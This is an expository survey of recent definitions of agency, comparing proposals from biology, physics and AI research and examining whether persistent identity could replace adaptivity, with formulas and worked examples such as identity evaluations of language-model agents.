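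To defend the intrinsic view, someone would have to give the same physical system to several teams, let each choose its own variables, and show that one procedure finds the same boundary and norms for every team. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest starting with existing models, using measures of stability to identify norms and measures of closure (how far the processes depend on one another in a loop) to identify the boundary.

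Abel and colleagues would have to say which reference frames are reasonable. They would then need two reasonable frames that lead to different answers about whether a clear case, such as a healthy adult human, is an agent, even though the people using the frames agree on what "goal" and "adapt" mean. The thermostat can't be that case, because people disagreed about it long before anyone proposed reference frames.

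## Definitions that choose other properties

People who agreed on what "goal" and "adapt" mean could still disagree about which systems are agents, because they might think other properties matter more. Since 2023, several definitions have dropped, weakened or replaced one of the four properties.

### Using stored information

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, wanted a definition that physicists could use, for instance when an interpretation of quantum mechanics refers to an observer. They thought the physicist Carlo Rovelli used "agent" too broadly, for any system that interacts with another, and that Giulio Tononi and his collaborators defined it too narrowly by requiring a minimal form of consciousness. The 2009 definition lies somewhere between these, but they objected that it still relies on norms and so doesn't fully explain agency in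 natural terms.

Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as a system that processes information and models its environment in a way that informs its later interactions with that environment. Sorting incoming data into categories counts as modelling, but merely storing data doesn't, because the system must also organise and use what it stores. The closest this definition comes to requiring goals is that stored information must make a difference to what the system does next. It doesn't require a standard by which the system can fail, as the 2009 definition does.

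A thermostat with two switching points seems to qualify, because it sorts readings into too cold, too warm and in between, and its response to an in-between reading such as 20°C depends on whether the last extreme was too cold or too warm.

Barzegar and colleagues think that an agent needs more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which its state can vary), because otherwise it has no structure for organising information. An electron has both a position and a spin, so they accept that a single electron could in principle sort its interactions by these two properties and count as an agent, though they admit that this is counterintuitive. An electron would not meet the four-property definition, because no goal regulates what it does.

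They call their definition very close to the 2009 one, and suggest that the 2009 conditions identify autonomous systems and that agents in their sense are a subclass of these. That can't be right if an electron can be an agent, because an electron isn't a network of processes that sustain one another. They also complain that Rovelli's notion is so thin that one may wonder how it differs from interaction, but a definition that admits electrons is open to much the same complaint. They reply that their definition still excludes anything without internal structure, and that one can add higher levels to it. At these levels, a system's models feed back into one another, or the system weighs up patterns from its past or simulates situations it has never met.

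### Components in different places

A more practical approach is to identify the components an agent needs to be effective. Four plausible ones are goals, situational awareness (knowing the relevant facts), planning capacity (working out what to do, given a goal and a situation) and implementation capacity (tools, money or staff to carry out the plan). A person usually has all four, but some can be present without the others. Someone who consults a coach has her own goals and knows her own situation, but gets the plan from the coach. A route planner on a phone can plan a route to any address, but has no goal of getting there.

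The list divides agents into components because future AI systems may not be single units the way people are. It therefore doesn't require a boundary around the components. For example, when a doctor acts on the known wishes of a patient in a coma, the patient supplies the goals and the doctor supplies everything else, so together they have all four components. The four-property list requires drawing a boundary first. If the boundary encloses only the patient, the system isn't the source of any action. The doctor alone is an agent, but the goal in this case comes from the patient. A boundary around both would give the same answer as the list of components, though it would be odd to draw one there if the doctor has other patients.

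### Knowing what actions lead to

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, propose a definition for AI systems that they call functional agency. It has three conditions:

1. The system generates actions that serve some objective, based on information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions relate to outcomes, which they call having an outcome model.
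3. When that relationship changes, it can adapt its behaviour so as to keep up or improve its performance.

Miehling and colleagues base their definition of functional agency on the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They add an outcome model, arguing that a system can't choose actions for the sake of an outcome unless it has some model of what its actions lead to. The objective can be the system's own or someone else's. They describe functional agency as autonomy in means, and contrast it with autonomy in ends, the 2009 requirement that the norms be the system's own.

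Each condition comes in degrees. Actions may depend on only the latest observation, a running summary of the situation, or flexible knowledge. The outcome model may contain only correlations, the effects of interventions, or what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Adaptation may mean adjusting to the context, changing the parameters of a policy, or rethinking the whole approach. A robotic gripper, for example, can update its parameters to compensate when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. Humans get the highest grade on all three conditions. A thermostat gets the lowest grade for generating actions and doesn't meet the other two conditions, so it isn't an agent.

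A self-driving car counts as adapting because it drives differently in different conditions. A thermostat also acts differently in different conditions, so its grade of "none" for adaptation seems harsh. The best defence of the grades is that a cold room doesn't change what heating will achieve, but a wet road does change what braking will achieve. The car is therefore responding to a change in the effects of its actions, as the third condition requires.

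Large language models also count as agents, at the lowest grade for both outcome model and adaptation. Their parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but they use what has already been said. This standard is more lenient than the causal test, under which a trained program is generally not an agent once its policy is frozen. It is also a stretch to call correlations between prompts and responses a model of the outcomes of the program's actions.

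Functional agency and the four-property list give different results for a bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient by a fixed rule. The bacterium responds to its surroundings and plausibly has a goal, but it doesn't represent what its swimming leads to. Its fixed rule also counts against it under functional agency, as it does in the causal test.

### Effects, plans and memory

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) complains that researchers use "agent" both for a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions and for a program that learns to play hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents therefore test different things, and policymakers may adopt whichever definition they find. She proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue objectives, which somebody else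 may have set, by planning and carrying out several steps. It must also keep and update some representation of its environment between interactions.

These requirements exclude purely reactive systems, including the neural network in AlphaGo if it chooses each move from the current board without searching ahead. Such a network could have all four properties on the list, since its moves depend on the position and we can predict them well by assuming it wants to win. The requirements also exclude a basic chatbot, which has no lasting effect on anything and keeps no record between conversations, though a language model that can operate other software may qualify.

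Systems that meet the minimum are then graded on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner does moderately well on autonomy and on coherence, since it stores a map and remembers where its charger is. It does worst on learning, because it can't improve with experience. Bent still counts it as an agent, although the 2009 definition excludes it. But Bent also says that static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed store of rules, fall below the minimum partly because they don't learn. This is inconsistent, since the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. The argument for excluding expert systems would be sounder if it relied only on their lack of effects and plans.

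Bent defines "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents, and avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight.

### Anticipation

In *A Matter of Time* (June 2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson return to biology and separate four conditions that they think other researchers conflate. A system has autonomy if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its membrane. It is goal-directed if it tends to compensate for disturbances in ways that keep it viable. It is an agent if it also anticipates, meaning that a structure the system itself produces and maintains changes how it deals with its environment before the relevant future conditions occur. It is open-ended if it can alter what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

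They require anticipation because they consider feedback too common. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, so that ability can't be what makes something an agent. They list the 2009 definition among the accounts that are too permissive in this way. This is unfair, since its conditions also exclude flames and thermostats.

The two definitions still differ. A protocell whose membrane lets in less food whenever too much has built up inside is correcting a problem that has already begun. That is enough to make it an agent under the 2009 definition and probably under the four-property list, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would call it goal-directed and not yet an agent. They also exclude some synthetic polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce, since nothing shows that the vesicles prepare for future conditions.

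They propose two measurements to detect anticipation. The first is a gain in prediction:

$$G_{\text{pred}} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error in predicting whether the system will remain viable from its present surroundings and immediate reactions alone, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the error after adding the internal variables that might carry the anticipation. One test case is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that coordinates its movements without a nervous system, perhaps through internal calcium oscillations. Suppose an observer who knows only its surroundings and immediate reactions can predict whether it will be well fed tomorrow no better than a coin toss, which gives an average error of 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5). If knowing the oscillations lets the observer predict correctly 80% of the time, and the observer gives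 each prediction a probability of 80%, the error falls to 0.50 and the gain is 0.19.

The second measurement, $G_{\text{int}}$, is how much worse the mould acts after an experimenter disrupts its oscillations than after similar but unrelated damage. Both measurements are necessary because a gain in prediction alone might reflect only a correlation, as with the barometer, and harm from the disruption alone might show only that the experimenter has broken ordinary feedback. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these measures as a first step, not a finished experimental programme.

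Requiring anticipation does not by itself exclude every thermostat. Some older thermostats act ahead of time, using a small heating element that warms the metal strip while the heater is on, so that the heater goes off shortly before the room reaches the set temperature. They still don't qualify as agents, because an agent has to produce and maintain its own means of anticipating, and a manufacturer supplied the heating element. That requirement comes from the same tradition as the 2009 definition, and it is the main criterion separating organisms from machines.

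### Judging what matters

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) discusses personal assistants that run all day. Suppose such an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. It may be right to raise the warning now, mention the lack of movement at the next pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages said a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. The assistant first has to judge whether to act at all, whereas much current work on AI agents is about how to carry out a task.

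Dias Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, proposes five elements of agency: perception, intent, "affective-conative inference", constraint and feedback. Affective-conative inference means weighing what matters now, and why, given the system's commitments and the situation of those it serves. It doesn't require the system to feel anything. Constraint determines what the system may do. In this definition, a system that entirely lacks even one of the five isn't an agent, however capable it is. Among systems that have all five, agency is a matter of degree. A thermostat isn't an agent because it responds to a fixed threshold without appraising anything.

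The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its oddest requirement is constraint. A program that pursues a goal with great skill and recognises no limit on what it may do would easily meet the four-property list, but it isn't an agent if constraint is necessary. (A program that has limits and breaks them still meets the requirement.) People who worry about a program without limits do so because it acts. Constraint seems to be more a feature we want in an assistant than a condition for being an agent.

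### The definitions compared

The table also includes the 1994 definition by Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, as an example of one built on persistence.

| Definition | Boundary | Source of action | Goals | Adaptivity | Persistence | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994) | assumed | absent | a specific purpose | absent | required | must be software |
| Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) | drawn by the system itself | required | the system's own | part of regulation | through self-maintenance | none |
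| Barzegar and colleagues (2023) | depends on perspective | interaction is enough | only the use of stored information | stored information affects later behaviour | absent | modelling; internal structure |
| Four components | may span several systems | implementation capacity | required | through situational awareness | absent | planning |
| Abel and colleagues (2025) | required | required | required | required | absent | all relative to a frame |
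| Miehling and colleagues (2025) | assumed | generates actions | required; may come from outside | required when effects change | absent | outcome model |
| Bent (2025) | assumed | lasting effects | required, with planning | goals adapt; learning graded | of stored information | state awareness |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) | maintained by the system | required | the system's own | required, ahead of events | through self-maintenance | anticipation |
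| Dias Ferreira (2026) | assumed | absent as a separate condition | "intent" | feedback | of commitments | appraisal; constraint |

Every definition in the table includes some version of goals, but the versions range from a cell's need to survive to an electron's use of information, so agreeing that agents have goals does little to determine what counts as an agent.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

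The 2009 definition and the four-property list treat agency as all or nothing, while most of the other recent definitions set a minimum and allow degrees above it. These positions are partly compatible, because a definition can have both a threshold for being an agent and a scale for comparing agents. In the same way, we can ask whether someone can swim at all and, if so, how well.

López-Díaz and Gershenson go further and reject a single scale. One of their measures is the share of a system's interpreting parts, such as receptors that link a signal to a response, that the system maintains itself:

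$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{weight of working parts the system maintains}}{\text{weight of all such parts}}$$

The weights reflect how much the system's viability depends on each part. If a cell maintains two working receptors with weights 5 and 3, and depends on its host for a third with weight 2, its share is 0.8. A thermostat's share is 0, because a factory made its sensor. But a high share doesn't guarantee anticipation, and an engineered controller can coordinate sensing and action very well with a share of 0. The paper therefore describes each system by a profile of several measures, and accepts that two systems may not be comparable, with neither more of an agent than the other.

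Whether the measures rise and fall together is a question of fact. If they always did, one scale would be enough, but Bent's vacuum cleaner, which has a fair memory and can't learn, suggests that they don't. Where to set the minimum depends mostly on what the definition is for. A regulator might want a low minimum to avoid missing risky systems, while a biologist studying the origin of life might want one that marks a change in how matter is organised. Facts could still help the biologist choose if there turned out to be a wide gap in nature, with few systems close to the minimum.

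### Mechanism or behaviour

The dispute about whether to look at a system's inner workings is a similar mixture. Two delivery robots might behave identically on every street where they have been tested, even though one works out its route from a map and the other follows a stored table of turns. Only the first has an outcome model, so Miehling and colleagues would treat the two differently, while an observer who judges by behaviour so far would treat them the same.

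That disagreement may disappear once a road closes, because the robot with the map finds another way while the other one stops or drives into the barrier. Looking inside a system often helps us predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, which defenders of the behavioural approach also want to do. Dias Ferreira combines the two approaches, requiring particular elements inside a system while holding that we infer agency from patterns of behaviour over time.

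A harder case is an imaginary robot whose table is large enough to cover every possible road closure, so that the two robots would never behave differently. People could agree about what each robot contains and what it will do, and still disagree about whether the one with the table is an agent. Which definition to choose then depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants parcels delivered has no reason to distinguish the robots, but someone who wants to explain how they find their way does.

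### Living systems or any system

Barzegar and colleagues don't restrict what an agent can be made of, while Bent, like Miehling and colleagues, is concerned with AI. López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory is about biological agency, and it requires a system to maintain the parts it uses to sense and act. Much of this disagreement comes from the different purposes of the definitions. Miehling and colleagues want to know how well a system can pursue a goal somebody gives it, so it doesn't matter for them whether the system would repair its own sensors. A biologist who wants to know how matter came to have goals at all can't start with systems whose goals came from an engineer.

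Part of the dispute is factual. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect an ordinary regulator mainly to adjust settings within a fixed arrangement of sensors and controls, and an agent to reorganise the arrangement itself when conditions change. They say their claim about anticipation would be weaker if the systems they rate as strongly agentive turned out only to adjust settings. If a robot with factory-made parts learned to use them in new ways to prepare for threats its designers hadn't foreseen, that would show that flexible anticipation doesn't depend on self-maintenance, and there would be less reason to require both.

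## Persistent identity over time in place of adaptivity

A boundary separates a system from its surroundings at one moment. Persistence connects a system across moments, making the thermostat on the wall today the same one that someone installed ten years ago. Either can be clear when the other isn't. When a bacterium divides, every cell has an intact membrane before and after, but there is no good reason to pick one of the two daughter cells as the original. London has clearly been the same city for centuries, although people disagree about where it ends. Biehl's patterns in space and time determine both boundary and persistence, but most tests for a boundary apply to only one moment.

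The 2025 list requires a boundary and doesn't mention persistence. Other definitions require persistence and either make adaptivity optional or don't list it separately. No published argument for replacing adaptivity with persistence has turned up, so the case for doing so has to rest on definitions that in effect make this replacement and on arguments made for other purposes.

### Definitions that require persistence

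Franklin and Graesser's definition, one of the oldest, comes closest to replacing adaptivity with persistence over time. It requires continuity and makes learning, which they also call "adaptive", optional. It still requires a timely response, so it drops adaptivity only in the sense of learning. How continuous an agent has to be is unclear. Franklin and Graesser ask, without answering, whether a payroll program would have some independence if it started itself on a certain day of the month. The program would still be idle for the rest of the month, but a heating thermostat is also mostly idle in summer.

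*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a newer list of four properties: agentic systems are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and they operate in open environments. A persistent system runs for a long time and accumulates experience that influences what it does later. An autonomous system decides when to act, whereas an ordinary online service waits for a request. An environment is open if the system isn't given a complete model of its task and must work out which observations matter and what its tools will do.

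Foster's list replaces the 2025 list's adaptivity with persistence and drops the boundary. But he still includes adaptation in goal-directedness, since pursuing an objective may require monitoring and revising a plan. His definition of persistence also includes some adaptivity, because it requires the system's past to affect its later behaviour. Without that requirement, a rock would count as persistent.

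Foster's working definition requires more adaptivity than the 2025 list does. It describes an agent by a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a "policy generator", which works out courses of action while the agent is running. This excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a group of computers and corrects any departure from a specified state, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Such a program can run for years and act without prompting, but a developer fixed its policy in advance. Foster also requires persistence, but doesn't say what it consists in. He asks whether an agent is still the same one if someone moves its memory to a new machine, and which is the original if someone makes two copies. He lists identity among the problems that researchers don't yet understand well enough to tackle directly.

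*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines an agent as someone who "remains recognizably the same across extended interaction", though it applies this definition only to systems that hold conversations. The paper distinguishes such agents from tools that people use once and from assistants that are helpful within a single session. An assistant that adapts well during a session but starts afresh in the next is therefore not yet an agent in this sense.

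### A lasting object with control over what happens

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, also leaves out goals. He uses "throwing a stone" to mean making a reliable difference to the outside world, which he says requires two things. An object must last long enough to have actions at all (agenthood), and its choice of action must change what happens outside it (agency). He tests both in a small simulated world, where a system has a position on a ring and can move left or right. The system also has a budget that it uses to act and to repair an internal part that sometimes gets damaged.

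To find out whether the object can last, Tsiokos computes its viability kernel, the largest set of states in which the system can keep itself safe indefinitely. Suppose a robot's battery holds up to 3 units and every move costs at least 1. The trip to the dock costs 2 and ends with a full battery. A robot with 1 unit left is still running, but it can't afford the trip and will soon stop. The kernel is therefore the states with 2 or 3 units. In general, the computation starts with all the states and repeatedly applies

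$$V(K) = \{\, s \in K : s \text{ is safe, and some affordable action keeps every possible outcome in } K \,\}$$

until no more states drop out. If nothing is left, the system can't be sure of surviving from any state, whatever it does.

A further measure tests whether a coarse description of the system settles down. For each label $x$ in the description, let $E(x)$ be the most likely label after a fixed number of steps. The defect is the share of labels for which

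$$E(E(x)) \neq E(x)$$

For example, suppose a room is described as cold, cool or warm, and in an hour a cold room usually becomes cool, a cool one becomes warm, and a warm one stays warm. Cool and warm pass, because both lead to warm after one hour and are still warm after two. Cold fails, because it leads to cool after one hour and warm after two. With one of the three states failing, the defect is 1/3.

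The last measure is empowerment, restricted here to sequences of actions that the system has the resources to carry out. A system counts as an agent if its kernel isn't empty, its defect is low and its empowerment is above zero.

Empowerment gave sensible results in the tests. A system with only one possible action scored 0 bits, however much it moved. When a clock determined what happened next, the score was 0 bits if the modeller counted the clock as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the modeller mistook its setting for the system's own action. When the effect of a move depended on its timing, so that left-then-right differed from right-then-left, median empowerment rose from 1.12 to 1.66 bits for two-step sequences but stayed at 1.05 for single steps. Making the system's moves more reliable raised empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

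For persistence, Tsiokos varied how often damage occurred and how much repair cost. The kernel had as many as 56 states when the system could easily pay for repairs, and none when damage was frequent and repair expensive. This result resembles the 2009 idea that an agent has to maintain itself. The evidence about stable descriptions is less convincing. In one experiment, allowing repairs cut the defect from 1 to 0, but the pattern didn't hold when he switched various features on and off:

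| Version of the simulated system | States in the kernel | Median empowerment (bits) | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main features | 64 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.79 | 1 |

Here the system that can't repair itself has the most stable description possible, even though there is no starting point from which it can be kept safe. The defect is also an odd measure of whether a system remains the same thing. The label in these experiments includes the system's position on the ring, so a system that moved steadily around the ring but otherwise stayed the same would fail, although a bacterium keeps its identity when it swims from one place to another.

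Tsiokos accepts that a system with high empowerment may be aimless. His definition depends on which actions are open to a system, not on why it takes them, so a self-repairing machine that otherwise pushed buttons at random could count as an agent. He also acknowledges that he hardly tested identity as a separate factor. The simulation is still good evidence that persistence and control are different, since each can change while the other stays the same.

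### What the exchange would change

If persistence replaced adaptivity in the 2025 list, the imaginary machine that solves a hundred Rubik's cubes from a stored list of turns would qualify as an agent, at least for anyone who accepts that it has a goal, because it is the same machine from the first cube to the last. A program that a developer starts in order to fix one fault, and that shuts down for good ninety seconds later, might no longer qualify, even though it responds to everything it finds. Most people would probably judge both cases the other way, so the change needs strong reasons.

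One reason to replace adaptivity is that it excludes too little. A thermostat meets the weak version by responding to its readings, and definitions that build feedback into goals make the property redundant. That may justify dropping adaptivity, but much the same objection applies to persistence. An action takes time, and Barandiaran and colleagues held that nobody could recognise an agent from a snapshot, so whatever acts already lasts at least as long as its action. Requiring only that much persistence excludes nothing that the other properties admit. A stricter requirement would need a minimum duration, and any figure will look arbitrary when applied to short-lived animals such as the mayfly, which lives as an adult for about a day.

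Rocks persist too, and better than mayflies. But as with boundaries, no property on the list has to exclude rocks by itself.

A second reason is that a system with a fixed policy can still act, as a bacterium seems to do when it climbs a sugar gradient by one unchanging rule. This is a good argument against requiring learning, and Franklin and Graesser's list doesn't require it. It isn't an argument against requiring responsiveness, because the bacterium responds to the sugar by following its rule.

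Responsibility is another reason to require persistent identity, since people who want to praise, blame, trust or sue an agent have to be able to find it again. *Synergy* (2026), a proposal for software agents that deal with one another on an open network, argues that without a lasting identity, no agent can build a reputation and nobody can delegate work based on a track record. These are good reasons to want agents that persist, but they don't show that something must persist to be an agent. People look for a swindler who used a false name once because he has already acted, even if they never find him.

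Replacing adaptivity with persistent identity also raises a logical difficulty, because learning already requires persistence. If a householder replaces a thermostat with one that has a better rule, the heating improves but neither thermostat has learned anything. For something to learn, the system that had the experience must be the one that later behaves differently. Everything that learns therefore persists, but many things persist without learning, so replacing learning with persistence can only let more systems in. Replacing responsiveness with persistence does make the definition stricter, because a program may respond within a conversation and be gone a minute later.

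### Whether a goal needs one bearer

The remaining reason is that a goal pursued over decades seems to need one agent who has it throughout. For example, a woman who starts paying into a pension at thirty expects to draw it herself at seventy, and her payments would be a gift if somebody else were going to draw it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives grounds for doubting this. Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions carried out later. In his best-known case, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both survivors remember the same childhood and have the same plans. The original person can't be identical to both, since they are two people. Yet each survivor is related to the original just as a lone survivor would have been. Parfit concluded that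 these connections matter much more than identity itself. If he is right, pursuing a goal for forty years requires that later stages remember the goal and carry it on, but not that all the stages be one thing in any deeper sense.

Christine Korsgaard replied in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that Parfit had overlooked the standpoint of someone who has to act. A person has one body and can do only one thing with it at a time, so she must settle the conflicts among her desires and act as one agent, whatever the metaphysics of persons turns out to be. She must also act as one agent over time, because most of what people choose, from a holiday to a career, takes a while to carry out, and choosing it means regarding the person who will carry it out as oneself.

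Korsgaard connects agency closely to persistence, but in a way that doesn't suit a list of separate properties. On her account, an agent is unified over time because it acts and plans, so an investigator couldn't test for persistence and action separately. Her argument also begins from the fact that a person has one body and so has to act as one agent. A program that can run in a thousand places at once doesn't face that pressure, or at least not in the same form.

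In *What Good Is a Diachronic Will?* (2009), Luca Ferrero argues that the ability to settle now what one will do later is valuable because it makes possible activities that are unified over time and don't merely continue. Writing a song over an afternoon is unified in this way because the third verse has to fit the first, whereas someone can hum all afternoon without any minute of the humming depending on the others. If Ferrero is right, agents need a lasting will to write songs or save for pensions, but there could still be simpler agents without one, such as bacteria, whose activity only continues.

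Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss go further in separating rationality from persistence. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden argues that what a person ought rationally to believe or prefer at a given time depends on her state of mind then. Her past beliefs have no special authority and count as evidence, just as another person's would. One of his reasons is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles like Parfit's before we can say what the survivors ought to believe. Moss defends a similar view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015).

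On this view, the saver's payment this month is rational because of what she wants and expects now, and whether next month's is rational will depend on what she wants and expects then. It doesn't follow that a momentary slice of a person can act, because even signing a form takes a few seconds. Hedden and Moss are writing about when attitudes are rational, not about what an agent is, but they weaken the argument from goals, since someone can assess a long project stage by stage without assuming a single bearer of its goal. Some long projects clearly had many bearers, such as cathedrals built by generations of masons, the first of whom never saw them finished. If the real bearer was the Church, the argument no longer gives us a reason to look for persistence in the masons.

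### Agents that can be copied and wiped

In a person, responding to the world and remaining the same person normally go together. They are easy to separate in a language-model agent, which consists of a language model and the prompts, memory files and tools that let it carry out tasks. For example, an agent might answer customers' letters for a shop. If the shop deletes the memory file, the agent replies to each letter as sensibly as before but doesn't remember any earlier ones. If the shop keeps the file and replaces the model, the agent remembers every customer but may treat them differently. If the shop copies both, there are two agents with an equal claim to be the original, as in Parfit's case. In all three cases, the agent still adapts its replies to the letters.

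In 2025, Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett argued in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that such systems have an identity crisis. They set four conditions:

- **Identifiability:** an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent during a single run, even a very short one.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one run to another, and small disturbances don't radically alter it.
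- **Consistency:** its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

They call these conditions necessary for agency but not sufficient, so a rock that meets them need not count as an agent. They also hold that "an immutable system is not agentic". So although they put more weight on persistence than almost anyone else in this literature, they don't offer it as a substitute for adaptivity.

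They trace the crisis to four features of language models. A model keeps no record of earlier queries, its outputs are partly random, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter them greatly. It also receives all its input as text, so it has no separate channel for the facts that define its identity. Memory files help, but in their view a file is just more text, which the model may contradict.

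Whether a system has the first of these features depends on where one draws its boundary. The model alone keeps no record, but the model and its memory file together do. We don't usually deny that a person has a lasting identity because some part of her brain stores nothing. The position paper replies that a person persists however anyone describes her, whereas rewording a prompt can change a language-model agent's aims. That difference is real but one of degree, and it seems to make such agents fragile more than it disqualifies them as agents. The paper accepts that how much all this matters is largely an empirical question.

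### Choosing what has to stay the same

Any test of persistence must specify what should stay the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes six things that people call persistence in these agents: keeping track of a conversation, resuming an interrupted task, remembering past events, keeping learned procedures, acting in a world that stays changed, and retaining permission to act. An agent can have any of these without the others. The shop's agent might lose its memory of every customer and still hold the password to the shop's bank account. The paper recommends reporting each one separately. It also finds much better evidence that agents can complete limited tasks than that they can manage obligations for weeks or months.

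Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, make the choice explicit. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other at all the times considered:

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\, a : \max_{s,u \in \mathcal{T}} d(a(s), a(u)) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $a(s)$ describes attribute $a$ at time $s$, $d$ measures the difference between two descriptions, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of times. Somebody has to choose all of these. A longer period or a smaller tolerance leaves fewer attributes in the identity.

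They also assume that "same agent" can be an equivalence relation, which implies that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A tolerance doesn't generally guarantee this. Suppose an agent's tone shifts by 0.1 each week and the tolerance is 0.15. The agents of weeks 1 and 2 count as the same, as do those of weeks 2 and 3, but those of weeks 1 and 3 don't, because they differ by 0.2. Philosophers long ago found this difficulty in theories that base personal identity on memory. Parfit responded by distinguishing direct connections from chains of overlapping ones. A chain makes the agents of all three weeks the same, but it would also let an agent change completely and still count as the same, if it changed slowly enough.

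For someone who accepts the argument that agency depends on a reference frame, replacing adaptivity with persistent identity means choosing which changes an agent can undergo and still be the same agent, instead of which changes count as adapting. The number of choices stays the same.

### Testing whether an agent stays the same

*Agent Identity Evals* turns the four conditions into scores and adds a fifth, recovery. To score identifiability, the tester starts an agent many times from the same prompt, asks who it is, and counts how many answers match. Continuity is the share of earlier facts, such as an ID number, that the agent recalls later in a session. Consistency is the share of reworded questions that get equivalent answers. Recovery is the share of a disturbance that corrections undo. If a misleading prompt moves the agent a distance of 0.4 from its original description and corrections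 bring it back to within 0.1, recovery is 0.75.

For persistence, the tester restarts the agent several times, asks each time who it is and what it is trying to do, and measures how much the answers differ. Slightly simplified, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average difference between one answer and the next}}{\text{largest difference between any two answers}}$$

The full version of the score adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Because the score divides each change by the largest difference found in the same test, it can't distinguish an agent that has hardly changed from one that has become something else by equal steps. Suppose that over eleven sessions an agent's self-description moves steadily in one direction by 0.1 each time. The first and last descriptions are 1.0 apart, and the score is 0.9. If the steps were only 0.001, the score would still be 0.9.

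Perrier and Bennett tried the scores on agents built from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Each of five experiments concentrated on one score and reported all five:

| Experiment | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling facts across turns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
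| Answering reworded questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate sessions, with and without memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correction after a disturbance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agents never reliably gave their assigned name and role. In the first experiment, the agent's role and version had drifted considerably by the sixth turn, while its catchphrase was fairly stable. The table is only weak evidence. Every entry is exactly 0 or 1, even though the scores are averages that could fall anywhere in between. This suggests very few trials or very strict thresholds. The paper's discussion also describes recovery in the fourth experiment as perfect, but the table gives it a score of 0.

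A second set of experiments is more relevant to whether agency requires persistence. After the identity tests, each agent had to choose tools for the stages of a plan, usually three to five times, while another model inserted irrelevant text. Agents that couldn't state their own name often planned well if they had suitable tools. In the experiment on separate sessions, agents scored perfectly on persistence with or without a memory that looked up stored text, but they planned worse with the memory. In the experiment on disturbances, an agent planned well although its recovery score indicated failure. If planning is a sign of agency, an agent can evidently have considerable agency while failing several identity tests. Perrier and Bennett expect that severe failure on all the tests would impair planning, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

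### Recalling facts and acting on them

An agent may be able to state every fact about itself without being guided by all of them at once. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes this precise. For example, an investment assistant might have a name, a role and a rule against recommending risky products. The model acts only on the text it is given, and its memory supplies whatever text resembles the current question. The assistant retrieves the rule and states it correctly when a user asks about its rules, but it may retrieve only market reports when the user asks where to invest £1,000.

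They call a part of an agent's identity active at a step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. Divide the agent's history into windows of several steps, and let $T$ be the set of windows. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every part is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step:

$$P_{\text{weak}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\forall i\; \exists j:\ \text{part } i \text{ is active at step } j\big]$$

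$$P_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j\; \forall i:\ \text{part } i \text{ is active at step } j\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 for a window that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of "for every part" ($\forall i$) and "there is a step" ($\exists j$). Strong persistence cannot exceed weak persistence, because if all parts are active at the same step, each part is active at some step.

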